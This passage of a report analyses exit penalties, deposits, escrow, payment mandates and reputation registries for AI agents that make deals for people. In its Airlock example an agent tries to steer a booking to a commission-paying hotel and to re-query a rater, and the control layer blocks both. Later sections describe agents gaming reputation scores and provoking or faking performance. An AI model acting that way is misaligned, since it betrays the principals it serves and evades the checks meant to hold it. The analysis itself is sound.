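People with little money may be unable to pay a deposit even if they would keep the deal. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss is about $100,000. Requiring operators to own $2 million would shut out some who would willingly pay that $100,000. Shavell proves that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm. People whose assets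 fall just short of the harm already have nearly the right incentives, so admitting them does almost no damage, and some of them have good reason to take part. Deposits exclude even more people than an asset requirement would, because a principal may own plenty but have little cash.

### Two deposits for one digital sale

When strangers trade a digital file for money, whoever goes first risks getting nothing back. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed a sale in which both put down deposits with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and that neither side can change. It relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file that serves as its fingerprint. The sale works as follows:

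1. The seller publishes the price and the file's hash and pays in a deposit.
2. The buyer, who already knows the correct hash, pays in the price and a second deposit.
3. The seller sends the buyer the file, encrypted and signed.
4. The buyer decrypts the file and checks its hash. The buyer then either accepts or complains, and a complaint must include the seller's signed message.
5. If the buyer accepts, the program pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, the program checks the message itself. A seller who sent the wrong file loses the deposit, and the buyer gets everything back. If the file was right, the seller gets the price and the buyer loses the deposit.

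If the complaint contains an unreadable message, the program can't determine which side produced it, so it destroys both deposits and the buyer's payment. If the buyer never answers, all the money stays locked permanently. Forfeited deposits never go to the other side, so neither side can profit by making the other look guilty.

The payoffs below assume a price of 100, a file worth 130 to the buyer and deposits of 20 each.

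| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Accepts | 100 | 30 |
| Right file | Complains anyway | 100 | 10 |
| Right file | Never answers | −20 | 10 |
| Wrong file | Complains | −20 | 0 |
| Unreadable message | Complains | −20 | −120 |
| Unreadable message | Accepts anyway | 100 | −100 |

The buyer does best by accepting the right file and complaining about the wrong one. The seller can foresee this, and earns 100 by sending the right file but loses 20 by sending the wrong one. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honest trade is the only equilibrium, however small the deposits are. This fits the formula above, because neither side gains by cheating. The buyer can't win back the price by complaining falsely, and the seller can't earn it by sending the wrong file.

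But the analysis leaves out the last row of the table, in which a buyer who receives an unreadable message loses 120 by complaining and only 100 by pretending that all is well. A seller who expects the buyer to pretend can send an unreadable message and still collect the price, and earns more that way if sending the real file costs anything at all. Honest trade then depends on buyers who are willing to lose another 20 to punish a seller who cheats.

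The same willingness to pay for revenge can ruin an honest sale. A buyer who already has the file can stay silent, which costs the buyer 20 and the seller 120. With both deposits at 100, those losses rise to 100 and 200, and with both at 1,000, they rise to 1,000 and 1,100. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say their proof doesn't cover spiteful people and suggest that larger deposits may help, although these also keep more people out. A buyer could also threaten to stay silent unless the seller gives a discount, and the threat would work if the seller believed it. An agent that promises to confirm delivery but never runs again causes the seller the same loss as a spiteful one.

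The design also needs a product that a program can check. It could work for a physical object in a locked box if the seller sells the digital key, but a hash can't verify that two movers turned up on Saturday. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow for physical goods that relies on the buyer to confirm delivery. For a $600 sale, each side locks up $1,200. Once the buyer confirms, the seller withdraws $1,800 and the buyer $600. A buyer who refuses to confirm forfeits that $600, so confirming is in the buyer's interest. But the scheme ties up $2,400, and a buyer who received a broken item must choose between confirming delivery and losing another $600.

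### Deposits against a dishonest auctioneer

Deposits can also keep the organiser of a market honest. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 5, the price should be 5, but an auctioneer who sees both can invent a bid of 9 and charge 9. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, looked for a way to make this unprofitable. Each bidder first sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the bid but hides it until the bidder reveals it. The auctioneer passes all the commitments to all the bidders before anyone reveals a bid.

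The auctioneer can still add envelopes from invented bidders and decide later which ones to open. In the paper's example, a single real bidder is equally likely to value the item at 1 or 2, and an honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest auctioneer adds a false bid of 2. If the real bid is also 2, the auctioneer opens the false bid and sells the item for 2. If the real bid is 1, the auctioneer leaves the false bid unopened and sells the item for 1. The dishonest auctioneer therefore earns 1.5 on average.

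Ferreira and Weinberg propose a fine for every unopened envelope, paid to the winner. If the fine and the real bid are both 1, an auctioneer who hides the false bid receives 1 and pays 1, and one who opens it leaves the item unsold, so either choice earns nothing. The auctioneer's average earnings fall back to 1, and cheating is no longer profitable. Because an invented bidder has no assets, every bidder has to deposit the fine in advance.

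The size of the fine needed depends on how the bidders' values are spread. If values have an upper limit, a fine above that limit always works because no sale could earn it back, but a much smaller fine is often enough. The table shows fines, worked out for particular cases, that the paper proves sufficient. The reserve price is the lowest price at which an honest auctioneer would sell.

| How bidders' values are spread | Sufficient fine |
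|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 100 | 50, which is the reserve price, for any number of bidders |
| Each doubling of the price loses three quarters of the buyers, one bidder | 8 times the reserve price |
| The same, ten bidders | 16,000 times the reserve price, and honesty still earns only 90% or more of what cheating could |
| Each doubling of the price loses half the buyers | None |

The first row is a thin-tailed distribution, in which very high values are rare. The auctioneer gains little from a very high false bid because hardly any real bidder would beat it. In the last row, the item sells one time in ten at a price of 10 and one time in a hundred at a price of 100, so every price earns 1 on average. Whatever the fine is, the auctioneer can add ten false bids far above it, each 100 times the one before. If the real bid is below all of them, the auctioneer opens them all and the item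 goes unsold. Otherwise, the auctioneer opens only the false bids below the real one and hides the rest. Each false bid adds nearly 1 to the average revenue. The auctioneer pays fines only when the real bid beats at least one false bid, which almost never happens. The average revenue is at least 9.8, compared with 1 for an honest sale.

The same difficulty affects exit deposits. If outside offers can be arbitrarily good, G has no limit and no fixed deposit prevents every breach.

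Later work changes the auction's rules to get around these limits. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) raises a bidder's deposit the longer the bidder stays in, which works for every distribution but takes more rounds. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) has everyone post bids on a public record, such as a blockchain, so that the auctioneer can't show different sealed bids to different bidders. This works for some heavier-tailed distributions but still needs large deposits. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) shows that the same deposits can fail if the auctioneer uses private messages instead of the public record. It also proves that no deposit is enough for some sales with complicated limits on which bidders can win together.

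### Spending mandates and card rules for agents

Companies' payment systems for AI agents mostly record what the user allowed and let the seller set the penalty for backing out. Google started the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, now develops it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of mandate, or digitally signed permission. A checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay.

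A user who is present signs the final order herself. Otherwise, she signs an "open" mandate with conditions, such as a van and two movers on Saturday for at most $600. The agent later fills in the details and signs a "closed" mandate with its own key. The seller and the payment companies check that the order meets her conditions. If the request is too vague, the seller can require her to return and confirm, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

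Under AP2, an agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one, which should stop it from booking three firms on one permission. But AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so the agent might break this rule, and the user could also sign several mandates. Developers can define new kinds of conditions, so a mandate could cap the exit penalty at $80. A firm that checked the mandate would then know the customer's limit. Under the optional safeguard in UNCITRAL's Model Law, that knowledge could stop the firm from enforcing a penalty of $120.

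AP2's specification contains no rules on cancellation or refunds. Its mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but it leaves the decision to others. PayPal says that under AP2 the user, the merchant or the card issuer is accountable, not the agent. Stone (2026) argued in *ADRP* that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction doesn't show that anyone fulfilled the contract, and so proposed an internet standard for disputes between agents. The draft was due to expire in October 2026.

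In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. Chargebacks weaken deposits paid by card, because a customer who loses an $80 deposit can dispute the charge, and the firm then has to show that she agreed to it.

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments in April 2026. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), by Chargeflow, a company that sells chargeback protection, says that Visa's rulebook of October 24 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent's provider does. The provider needs the cardholder's consent and instructions with an expiry date, and must keep the order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The rules add no new dispute procedure. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* objects that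 such records preserve what the agent bought but not how it interpreted the user's request.

American law treats debit and credit cards differently, and regulators haven't applied either set of rules to AI agents. Under debit card rules, a consumer who gives her card to someone else is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond the agreed limit, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. If an agent counts as such a person, a woman whose agent spent $900 instead of $600 would owe the full $900. Credit card rules limit her liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a purchase counts as authorised even if the agent only appeared to have authority, and a court might well find that it did.

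| Scheme | Who can cancel | Who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | Depends on the seller's terms and consumer law | Not settled | No figures in AP2's documents |
| Visa's October 2026 rules | The same, but the cardholder can also end consent to repeat purchases | The cardholder, unless an existing dispute right applies | Hundreds of pilot purchases by December 2025, according to Chargeflow |

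The other public evidence of use also comes from trials. Visa describes a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants under controlled conditions. Mastercard announced live agent payments across Latin America and the Caribbean, also in controlled environments. Neither announcement shows how often customers dispute or cancel such purchases. Some banks block agents that don't use an approved route. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that shop with card details their users gave them.

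Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, the merchant is responsible for delivery and returns, and the user keeps their normal card rights, as Wagman notes. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, which isn't law yet. According to Chargeflow's summary, a consumer who buys through an agent would keep all her consumer rights, which would include the 14-day right to withdraw from many purchases.

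### Insurance and guarantors

A third party with money can also guarantee the obligations of a principal who has little. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The value of the promise depends on what counts as an error. Ordering two televisions instead of one clearly counts, but booking a hotel 40 minutes from the beach may not.

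Poor principals have little reason to buy such cover. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a loss of $100,000 spends 70 per cent of the premium on losses that the victim would otherwise have borne. A legal duty to insure can fix this. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of $1 million. Without insurance, that person's expected cost is $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium alone is $5,000, so the person has a better reason to avoid the activity if it isn't worth the risk.

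Insurance also makes people more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are and charges careless people more. If the insurer can't observe this, compulsory insurance can make people less careful, because they no longer have even their own assets at stake. An insurer could test an AI agent before covering it and read its records afterwards, which is harder to do with a human shopper. But the test is of little use if the principal later changes the agent's instructions.

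A guarantor can also lend a deposit to someone who lacks the cash. In staking schemes, participants lock up assets that a program can seize if they misbehave. *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments* (2026) proposes that users who want to spend more than their locked assets allow borrow from guarantors, who compete in an auction to offer the lowest interest rate. A large enough group of guarantors could agree to keep rates high. The winning bids must also be public, which reduces borrowers' privacy, because guarantors who can't see past results would charge every borrower as a bad risk. Staking operators and insurers don't appear to have published figures on how often they pay for deals that AI agents break.

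### Preventing breach instead of pricing it

All these schemes let an agent break a deal and then make someone pay. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes to stop the agent from breaking it, partly because money can't undo every kind of harm. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock and can act on the world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the Airlock leaves the search to the untrusted agent.

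In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 of the family's money, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides chose at signing. The Airlock also holds €300 in escrow as the agency's fee. Once the agency's agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

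The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. Later, the agent gets an email from someone posing as the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to another address. No valid proof exists for either action, so the Airlock can block both without recognising the conflict of interest or the fraud.

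Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even if the agent is malicious, and have checked the proofs by computer. The parties don't have to trust the agent, but they must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. If the booking tool can charge more than its description states, the agent can exceed the budget even with a valid proof. The family must also accept the AI model's ratings as final and make sure that the formal terms match what it wanted, since a hotel rated 8 may still be 40 minutes from the beach.

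The Airlock can block forbidden actions but can't make an idle agent work. If the agency finds a better client after booking one night, it can stop working for the family. The family gets its €300 back when the contract expires, but it may have paid for a hotel it can no longer use. The agency loses only the fee it hasn't earned yet, so the family would still need a deposit from the agency to cover the hotel cost.

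The family's contract has no such way out. Suppose someone falls ill after the agent has booked the first night. The other two nights would cost €800, and the agency needs to do another €50 of work to earn its €300. If the agent carries on, the family spends another €1,100 on a trip it can't take, and the agency makes €250. If the family could pay €270 to end the contract, it would save €830 and the agency would make €20 more. They could make a side agreement to do this, but one would have to trust the other to pay or to stop work.

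Smaller changes cause the same problem. If the last suitable hotel would bring the total to €2,010, the agent can't book it, even if the family would pay the extra €10. The parties could reduce these losses by writing an exit price into the formal contract and adding a tool that pays the agency a fixed sum from escrow and returns the rest to the family. They could then set a price for cancelling a hotel room and still forbid the agent outright from sending the passport to a stranger.

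## Reputation as a cost of breach

Reputation can deter a breach even when a party has no cash for a deposit. If other traders learn that the party broke a deal, they may refuse to deal with it or offer it worse terms, and the profit it loses acts as a penalty. Nobody has to lock up money or go to court, but the victim of the breach receives nothing, and the penalty is only as large as the profit the party stands to lose on future trades.

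### How much future trade can secure

Suppose a removal firm makes one deal per period and earns a profit of π (pi) on each. It gives the next period a weight of δ (delta), a number below 1 that allows for interest and for the chance that the firm closes. If it breaks a deal, it gains G once, every customer finds out, and nobody hires it again. The profit it gives up is worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

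A firm that cares only about money therefore keeps the deal if

G ≤ δπ/(1 − δ)

With a profit of $20 per deal and a δ of 0.9, the cap is $180. The firm would send one mover instead of two to save $200, but not to save $120. If δ were 0.8, the cap would be $80 and the firm would cheat in both cases. If customers heard about only half of all breaches, the cap would halve. A deposit raises the cap, so a firm that would lose $180 in trade and a $50 deposit wouldn't cheat for any gain up to $230.

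Profit here means what the firm earns beyond what it could make elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that without such profit, reputation can fail to prevent cheating even if customers tell one another everything. When competition pushes the price down to cost, profit (π) is zero, and a firm that cheats loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers who want honest service therefore have to pay extra for it. At a δ of 0.9, the firm must earn at least $13.33 on every job to make the $120 saving unattractive. New firms don't compete this premium away, because firms spend it on things they can't resell, such as advertising, which lose their value if customers leave.

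Klein and Leffler also consider a firm that cheats by selling as much as it can before customers find out. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a high enough premium can keep firms honest unless cheating would let a firm expand its output by more than 20 times. A removal firm has too few vans to expand that much, but an agent that sells digital work might be able to do it in an afternoon.

### Starting again under a new name

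Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat can't return to the industry under another name, but an AI agent often can. If a new identity costs c and newcomers get the same terms as everyone else, the agent can break its deal, pay c and carry on trading. The condition becomes

G ≤ c or δπ/(1 − δ), whichever is smaller

With an identity that costs $1, the cap in the example falls from $180 to $1, however profitable the later deals are.

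Customers can raise the cap by treating newcomers worse. If they pay a newcomer $10 less on each of its first five deals, starting again costs about $38, including the $1 and giving later deals less weight. To deter the breach that saves $120, they would have to pay about $32 less per deal, so an honest newcomer would lose $12 on each of its first five deals.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proved that some burden on newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names freely. In its game, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each. With fixed names, nearly everyone can cooperate all the time. With free name changes, newcomers have to cooperate even though established players sometimes defect against them. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each period, the paper's formulas imply that established players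 defect in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers, and that the average payoff is about 0.95.

No other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. For example, if players trusted newcomers only if nobody had misbehaved in the previous period, newcomers would hardly ever be trusted, because in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every period.

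An entry fee lets newcomers be trusted at once, but like a deposit, it can shut out poor people if it is large enough to deter wealthy ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. A fee must exceed 100 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1, but a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 over a lifetime in the game. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests instead capping the value of transactions by agents with little trust and requiring oversight of them. By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, these limits are more wasteful than dues paid to established traders, because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up.

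"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors a certificate that each person can obtain only once for each market. An intermediary checks the person's identity and signs a pseudonym, using encryption that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. Someone who breaks a deal can return under a new name only without a certificate, and other traders would distrust a newcomer who lacked one. A principal with one certificate could run a hundred agents, but all of them would trade under the same name.

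A long record doesn't always make an agent safer. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that a better reputation attracts more business, which gives the agent more to steal as well as more to lose. The paper's simulations use a fee of 6 per cent and let a dishonest agent take 70 per cent of the money it handles. An agent that handles $10,000 a month could take $7,000. At a δ of 0.9, its fees from this month onwards are worth $6,000, so theft pays $1,000 more than honesty. If its business doubles, the difference is $2,000. A fixed cost of $1,500 for misconduct would deter the smaller theft but not the larger one. At a δ of 0.95, the fees on $10,000 a month are worth $12,000, and more business makes honesty more attractive. When records change slowly and nobody posts a stake, temptation rises with reputation if the share an agent can steal exceeds its percentage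 fee divided by 1 − δ.

### Whose record it is

A bad record deters breach only if it hurts whoever decides on the breach and keeps the gain. A human trader usually makes the decision, keeps the gain and bears the record. An AI agent's record could belong to the running copy of the program, the model behind it, the model's developer or the principal. Suppose a breach gains the principal $50, and a bad mark costs whoever bears it $200 in later profit. Suppose also that a new copy costs $1 and that 1,000 principals use the same model equally.

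| Whose record | Reputational cost to the principal | Reputational cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | $1 for a new copy | None |
| The model | $0.20 | $199.80, spread over the other 999 users |
| The developer | None | $200 to the developer |
| The principal | $200 | None |

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that each agent create its own identifier when it starts and begin trading immediately, with others signing permanent records of any misbehaviour. But a principal can discard an agent with a bad record and start a new one, so the record gives the principal little reason to turn down a $50 gain from breach. Wyse and colleagues note that agents which people can start and stop at will may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs.

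A single record for the whole model harms honest principals when other people breach. Klein and Leffler describe the same problem among firms that customers can't tell apart. Each firm that cheats bears only a small part of the lost trade, so quality falls. A model's record is also a poor guide to how it will act in any one deal, because its behavior depends so much on its instructions, as ContractSim's prompts about future contracts showed. Still, a model-wide record gives strangers some information, and it gives the developer a reason to train the model to keep its deals.

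The developer can change how all its agents behave, but it gets none of the savings from a worthwhile cancellation. If cancelling the van would save the woman $150 and cost the firm $40, a developer worried about its own record would still want her agent to keep the booking. Counting faults against the developer's record makes more sense when the developer controls them, as when an assistant promises to confirm a booking and never does.

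The law normally binds the principal, who gains from a breach and chooses the agent's instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a human principal so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one and hold that principal to a single record. But a family that hires movers twice in a decade has little future business with movers to lose. Its record would have to cover many kinds of purchases to deter much, and that would show strangers more of the family's life.

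### When a party leaves and pays in full

Someone who breaks a contract and refuses to pay deserves a bad record, but it is less clear how to treat someone who leaves under the contract's terms and pays the decommitment penalty.

Suppose cancellations do count against a customer. In the house move, the woman's agent can save her $150 by switching firms, and an $80 penalty covers the first firm's average loss. If a cancellation on her record also costs her $100 in worse terms later, leaving costs her $180. Her agent therefore stays, and the two sides miss an average joint gain of $70. They could reduce the penalty to offset the harm to her reputation, but the firm would then receive less than it loses. Even with no penalty, the $100 would deter some switches that would produce a joint gain, because it exceeds the firm's $80 average loss.

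If paid exits were not recorded, the agent that reserved nine sellers at a penalty of $1 and dropped eight would look to the next seller like a customer who had never cancelled.

A compromise is to publish how often each party leaves and pays, without treating an exit as misconduct. If a customer's exit rate is e, the seller's loss from an exit is L and the penalty is k, the seller expects to lose

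e(L − k)

If a seller loses $10 each time a customer leaves a deal and the penalty is $1, a customer who leaves one deal in ten costs the seller an average of $0.90 per deal, while the agent that drops eight deals in nine costs $8. The seller can charge that agent more or ask for a higher penalty. If the penalty is $10, neither customer costs the seller anything, so the exit rate doesn't matter. Exit rates are therefore most useful when penalties are lower than the seller's loss, either because the seller advertises cheap cancellation or because the law requires it.

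A few deals can be enough to reveal a customer who habitually reserves more sellers than they need. Suppose one customer in 100 reserves nine sellers at a time and keeps only one, while the rest leave one deal in ten. If exits are independent, a customer who has left two deals out of two has a 44 per cent chance of being an over-reserver, and one who has left three out of three has an 88 per cent chance. An honest customer will occasionally leave several deals in a row, perhaps because of an illness, so a seller should respond with a higher penalty rather than a refusal.

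Agents can also make their exit rates look better. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent that backed out of eight of its nine van bookings could lower its exit rate from 89 to 16 per cent by making 40 trivial purchases. Weighting each deal by its value would prevent most of this. A record could also show the penalty and the notice given, since cancelling a month ahead and paying $80 does less harm than cancelling the night before and paying $1. Overlapping bookings are more direct evidence of insincere commitment, because nobody needs three vans for the same move. A booking platform could count them privately and raise the penalty for the second and third. None of these measures works if the principal can make each booking under a different name.

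### What ratings did on eBay

Friedman and Resnick cite two early studies of eBay, by Lucking-Reiley and colleagues and by Bajari and Hortaçsu, which suggest that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for at least some kinds of product. Neither study found a clear effect of positive comments. This is some evidence that a bad record costs money, but the studies concern human sellers and do not cover paying to leave a contract.

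Sellers behaved as though bad ratings mattered. After a mix-up, one sent a buyer a cheque for more than the item had cost and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Later customers would have learned nothing about the mix-up. eBay's founder urged users to post negative comments when a seller deserved them, apparently because users were holding back for fear of getting one in return. Sellers' records look better than their conduct when buyers are paid not to complain or are afraid to.

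Newcomers took on more risk in practice too. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the person without an established reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would send one back.

### Registries for AI agents

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for keeping such records about AI agents on a blockchain. It describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients, and the validation registry stores the results of independent checks on an agent's work. Feedback can carry labels that developers choose, so a market could use one to mark paid exits. An agent can attach a reply to a complaint, for instance to show that it gave a refund.

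An agent's owner can sell its identity token, and the agent's record goes with it. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that a rating earned before a sale doesn't guarantee the same results afterward. Another proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would make penalties stay with an agent's main identity even if the agent cuts its links to registrations on other blockchains. But a principal who can create a new main identity could still avoid the penalties.

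In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, on the three blockchains with the most ERC-8004 activity. Their study covered the period from the launch in late January 2026 to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
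| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This doesn't prove that the accounts had one owner, since a platform might fund many customers' accounts. But reviewers in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

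The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. One top rating is enough to lift the typical agent above 90. The registry's summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the numbers that go into it, so one extreme entry can also ruin a good record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and a single entry of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Many entries aren't ratings, since some reviewers used the field to record revenue in dollars.

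At these prices, a bad score is hardly a penalty, because the agent can repair it for less than a cent on two of the three blockchains. Little money has been at stake so far, with the median agent on Base having received $0.70 in payments. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction and limiting each principal's influence, however many accounts it opens. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a score alone doesn't limit how much a buyer's agent may risk. Even an honest record worth $180 in future profit can't secure a $5,000 prepayment.

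Payments are harder to fake than reviews. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 66 million payments made by AI agents between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. Their rating system finds the other customers of the providers a buyer already pays, and looks at where else those customers spend money. To appear in that network, a cheat has to pay providers it doesn't control. In simulated attacks, manipulating the best-performing version of the rating cost about 20 per cent of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard method that counts shared customers. That version also ranked the buyer's actual next provider first for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent for a simple count of each provider's customers.

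These ratings show where customers spend money, which is only indirect evidence that a provider keeps its word. They would also need adjusting for contracts with exit penalties. If a customer paid a provider $80 to get out of a deal, the system would count the payment as a purchase, and the provider's rating could rise.

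## What capable agents could do to these rules

In Sandholm and Lesser's model, each party can only stay or leave. Real contracts allow other moves, such as turning up at an unreasonable hour or lying about a rival offer, and an agent that searches well for profit may find them. Researchers have seen AI models cheat at many kinds of task, but seldom in contracts with an exit fee, so most predictions about how agents would handle such fees rest on arithmetic or conjecture.

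### Making the other side leave

The party left behind collects the penalty, so it may want the other side to go. In the model's main example, the price is 52.5 and the buyer's penalty is 30. The seller gets 52.5 if the contract goes ahead, and its outside offer y plus 30 if the buyer leaves. It prefers the buyer to leave when

y + 30 > 52.5, or y > 22.5

Since y is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110, this happens about 80 per cent of the time. The buyer would collect 20 if the seller left, so it prefers the seller to leave whenever its own outside offer x is below 72.5. In 58 per cent of cases, each side would like the other to leave and pay.

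Better penalties reduce this temptation but don't remove it. Even with the best penalties for this example, which fully compensate each side on average, half of the sellers who keep the contract would prefer that the other side back out. A fixed penalty overpays sellers with good outside offers and underpays those with bad ones.

The model doesn't let either side act on this wish, but a contract's wording often does. If the woman's contract promises "a van and two movers on Saturday", the removal firm can announce that the van will arrive at five in the morning. Suppose her best alternative costs $540. With the $80 penalty, leaving would cost her $620, so she plans to stay and pay $600. If the early start is as bad for her as losing $30, staying now costs her the equivalent of $630. Her agent cancels, and the firm collects the $80 and sells the Saturday slot to someone else.

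In the two-party example, a seller with an outside offer of 40 gains 17.5 if the buyer leaves. If the seller can make the service worth 20 less to the buyer without breaking any term or spending anything, the buyer leaves when x is below 42.5 instead of 22.5. The seller gains 3.5 on average. The buyer loses 13.5 on average, mostly because it usually stays and puts up with the worse service.

A seller who wants the buyer to leave doesn't always need to spoil the service. Suppose the seller's outside offer is 80 and the buyer's is 30, and neither would leave under the original terms. The seller can offer to accept a penalty of 20 instead of 30. The buyer then leaves and pays 50 in total instead of 52.5, and the seller gets 100 instead of 52.5. A discount can work whenever parting leaves the two better off in total. Spoiling the service is profitable when parting would not benefit them in total,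 or when the seller insists on the full 30.

By these figures, a firm would profit from provoking its customer into cancelling, but they are not evidence that AI agents do this. American law requires good faith in performing a contract, so a court might refuse the penalty to a firm that drove its customer away. But the customer would have to show that the firm chose the five o'clock start to make her cancel and not for ordinary scheduling reasons, and hardly anyone would sue over $80.

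### Sending the penalty to someone else

One remedy, proposed by Cooter and Porat (2002) in *Anti-insurance*, is for a party who fails to perform to pay damages to a third party instead of to the other side. The third party pays both sides in advance for the right to collect these damages. The party who breaches still has to pay, but the other side gains nothing from the breach. Cooter and Porat call this anti-insurance because it strengthens incentives by magnifying risk, whereas insurance spreads risk and weakens incentives.

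The table applies the idea to the buyer's penalty of 30 in the main example and keeps the seller's penalty unchanged. The gains are averages relative to having no contract. They exclude any advance payment and assume that nobody provokes anyone.

| Share of the buyer's penalty that the seller receives | Chance that the seller wants to be left | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Third party's average receipts |
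|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 6.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Half | 66% | 4.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| None | 52% | 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The remedy only partly works. A seller with an outside offer of 40 no longer wants the buyer to leave, but one with an offer of 70 still does, because 70 is more than the price of 52.5 even without a penalty. The seller waits less for the buyer to leave first, so the three gains together rise from 10.9 to 12.2.

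The seller loses most of its gain unless the third party pays for its rights when the contract is signed. If the third party paid the seller a fair price of 4.8, the seller's gain would return to 6.4, but the seller would still carry more risk. If the buyer left when the seller's only other offer was 10, the seller would get 10 instead of 40.

The buyer and seller would also have reason to cheat the third party. A buyer with an outside offer of 10 would pay 40 in total if it left openly. It could instead pay the seller 20 to say they had cancelled by mutual consent. The buyer would then pay 30 in total, the seller would get 20 on top of its own outside offer, and the third party would get nothing. A third party that foresaw this would pay little in advance. The contract could apply the penalty to mutual cancellations too, but that would discourage useful ones.

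The third party might provoke breaches itself. A booking platform that collected the penalties would profit from showing customers cheaper vans just after they had booked.

### Performing in form only

A party can avoid an exit penalty by staying in the contract and doing as little as the wording allows. Suppose the removal firm finds a second job on the same Saturday. Dropping the woman's booking to take it would add $150 to the firm's profit. The firm could instead keep both jobs and send two exhausted movers to her at nine in the evening, which would add $60 after overtime.

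With a penalty of $80, cancelling earns the firm $70, so it cancels openly. With a penalty of $100, cancelling earns only $50, so it sends the tired movers. In general, let g be the gain from leaving, k the penalty, and θ (theta) the share of that gain that a party can get while appearing to perform. The party leaves openly only if

k < (1 − θ)g

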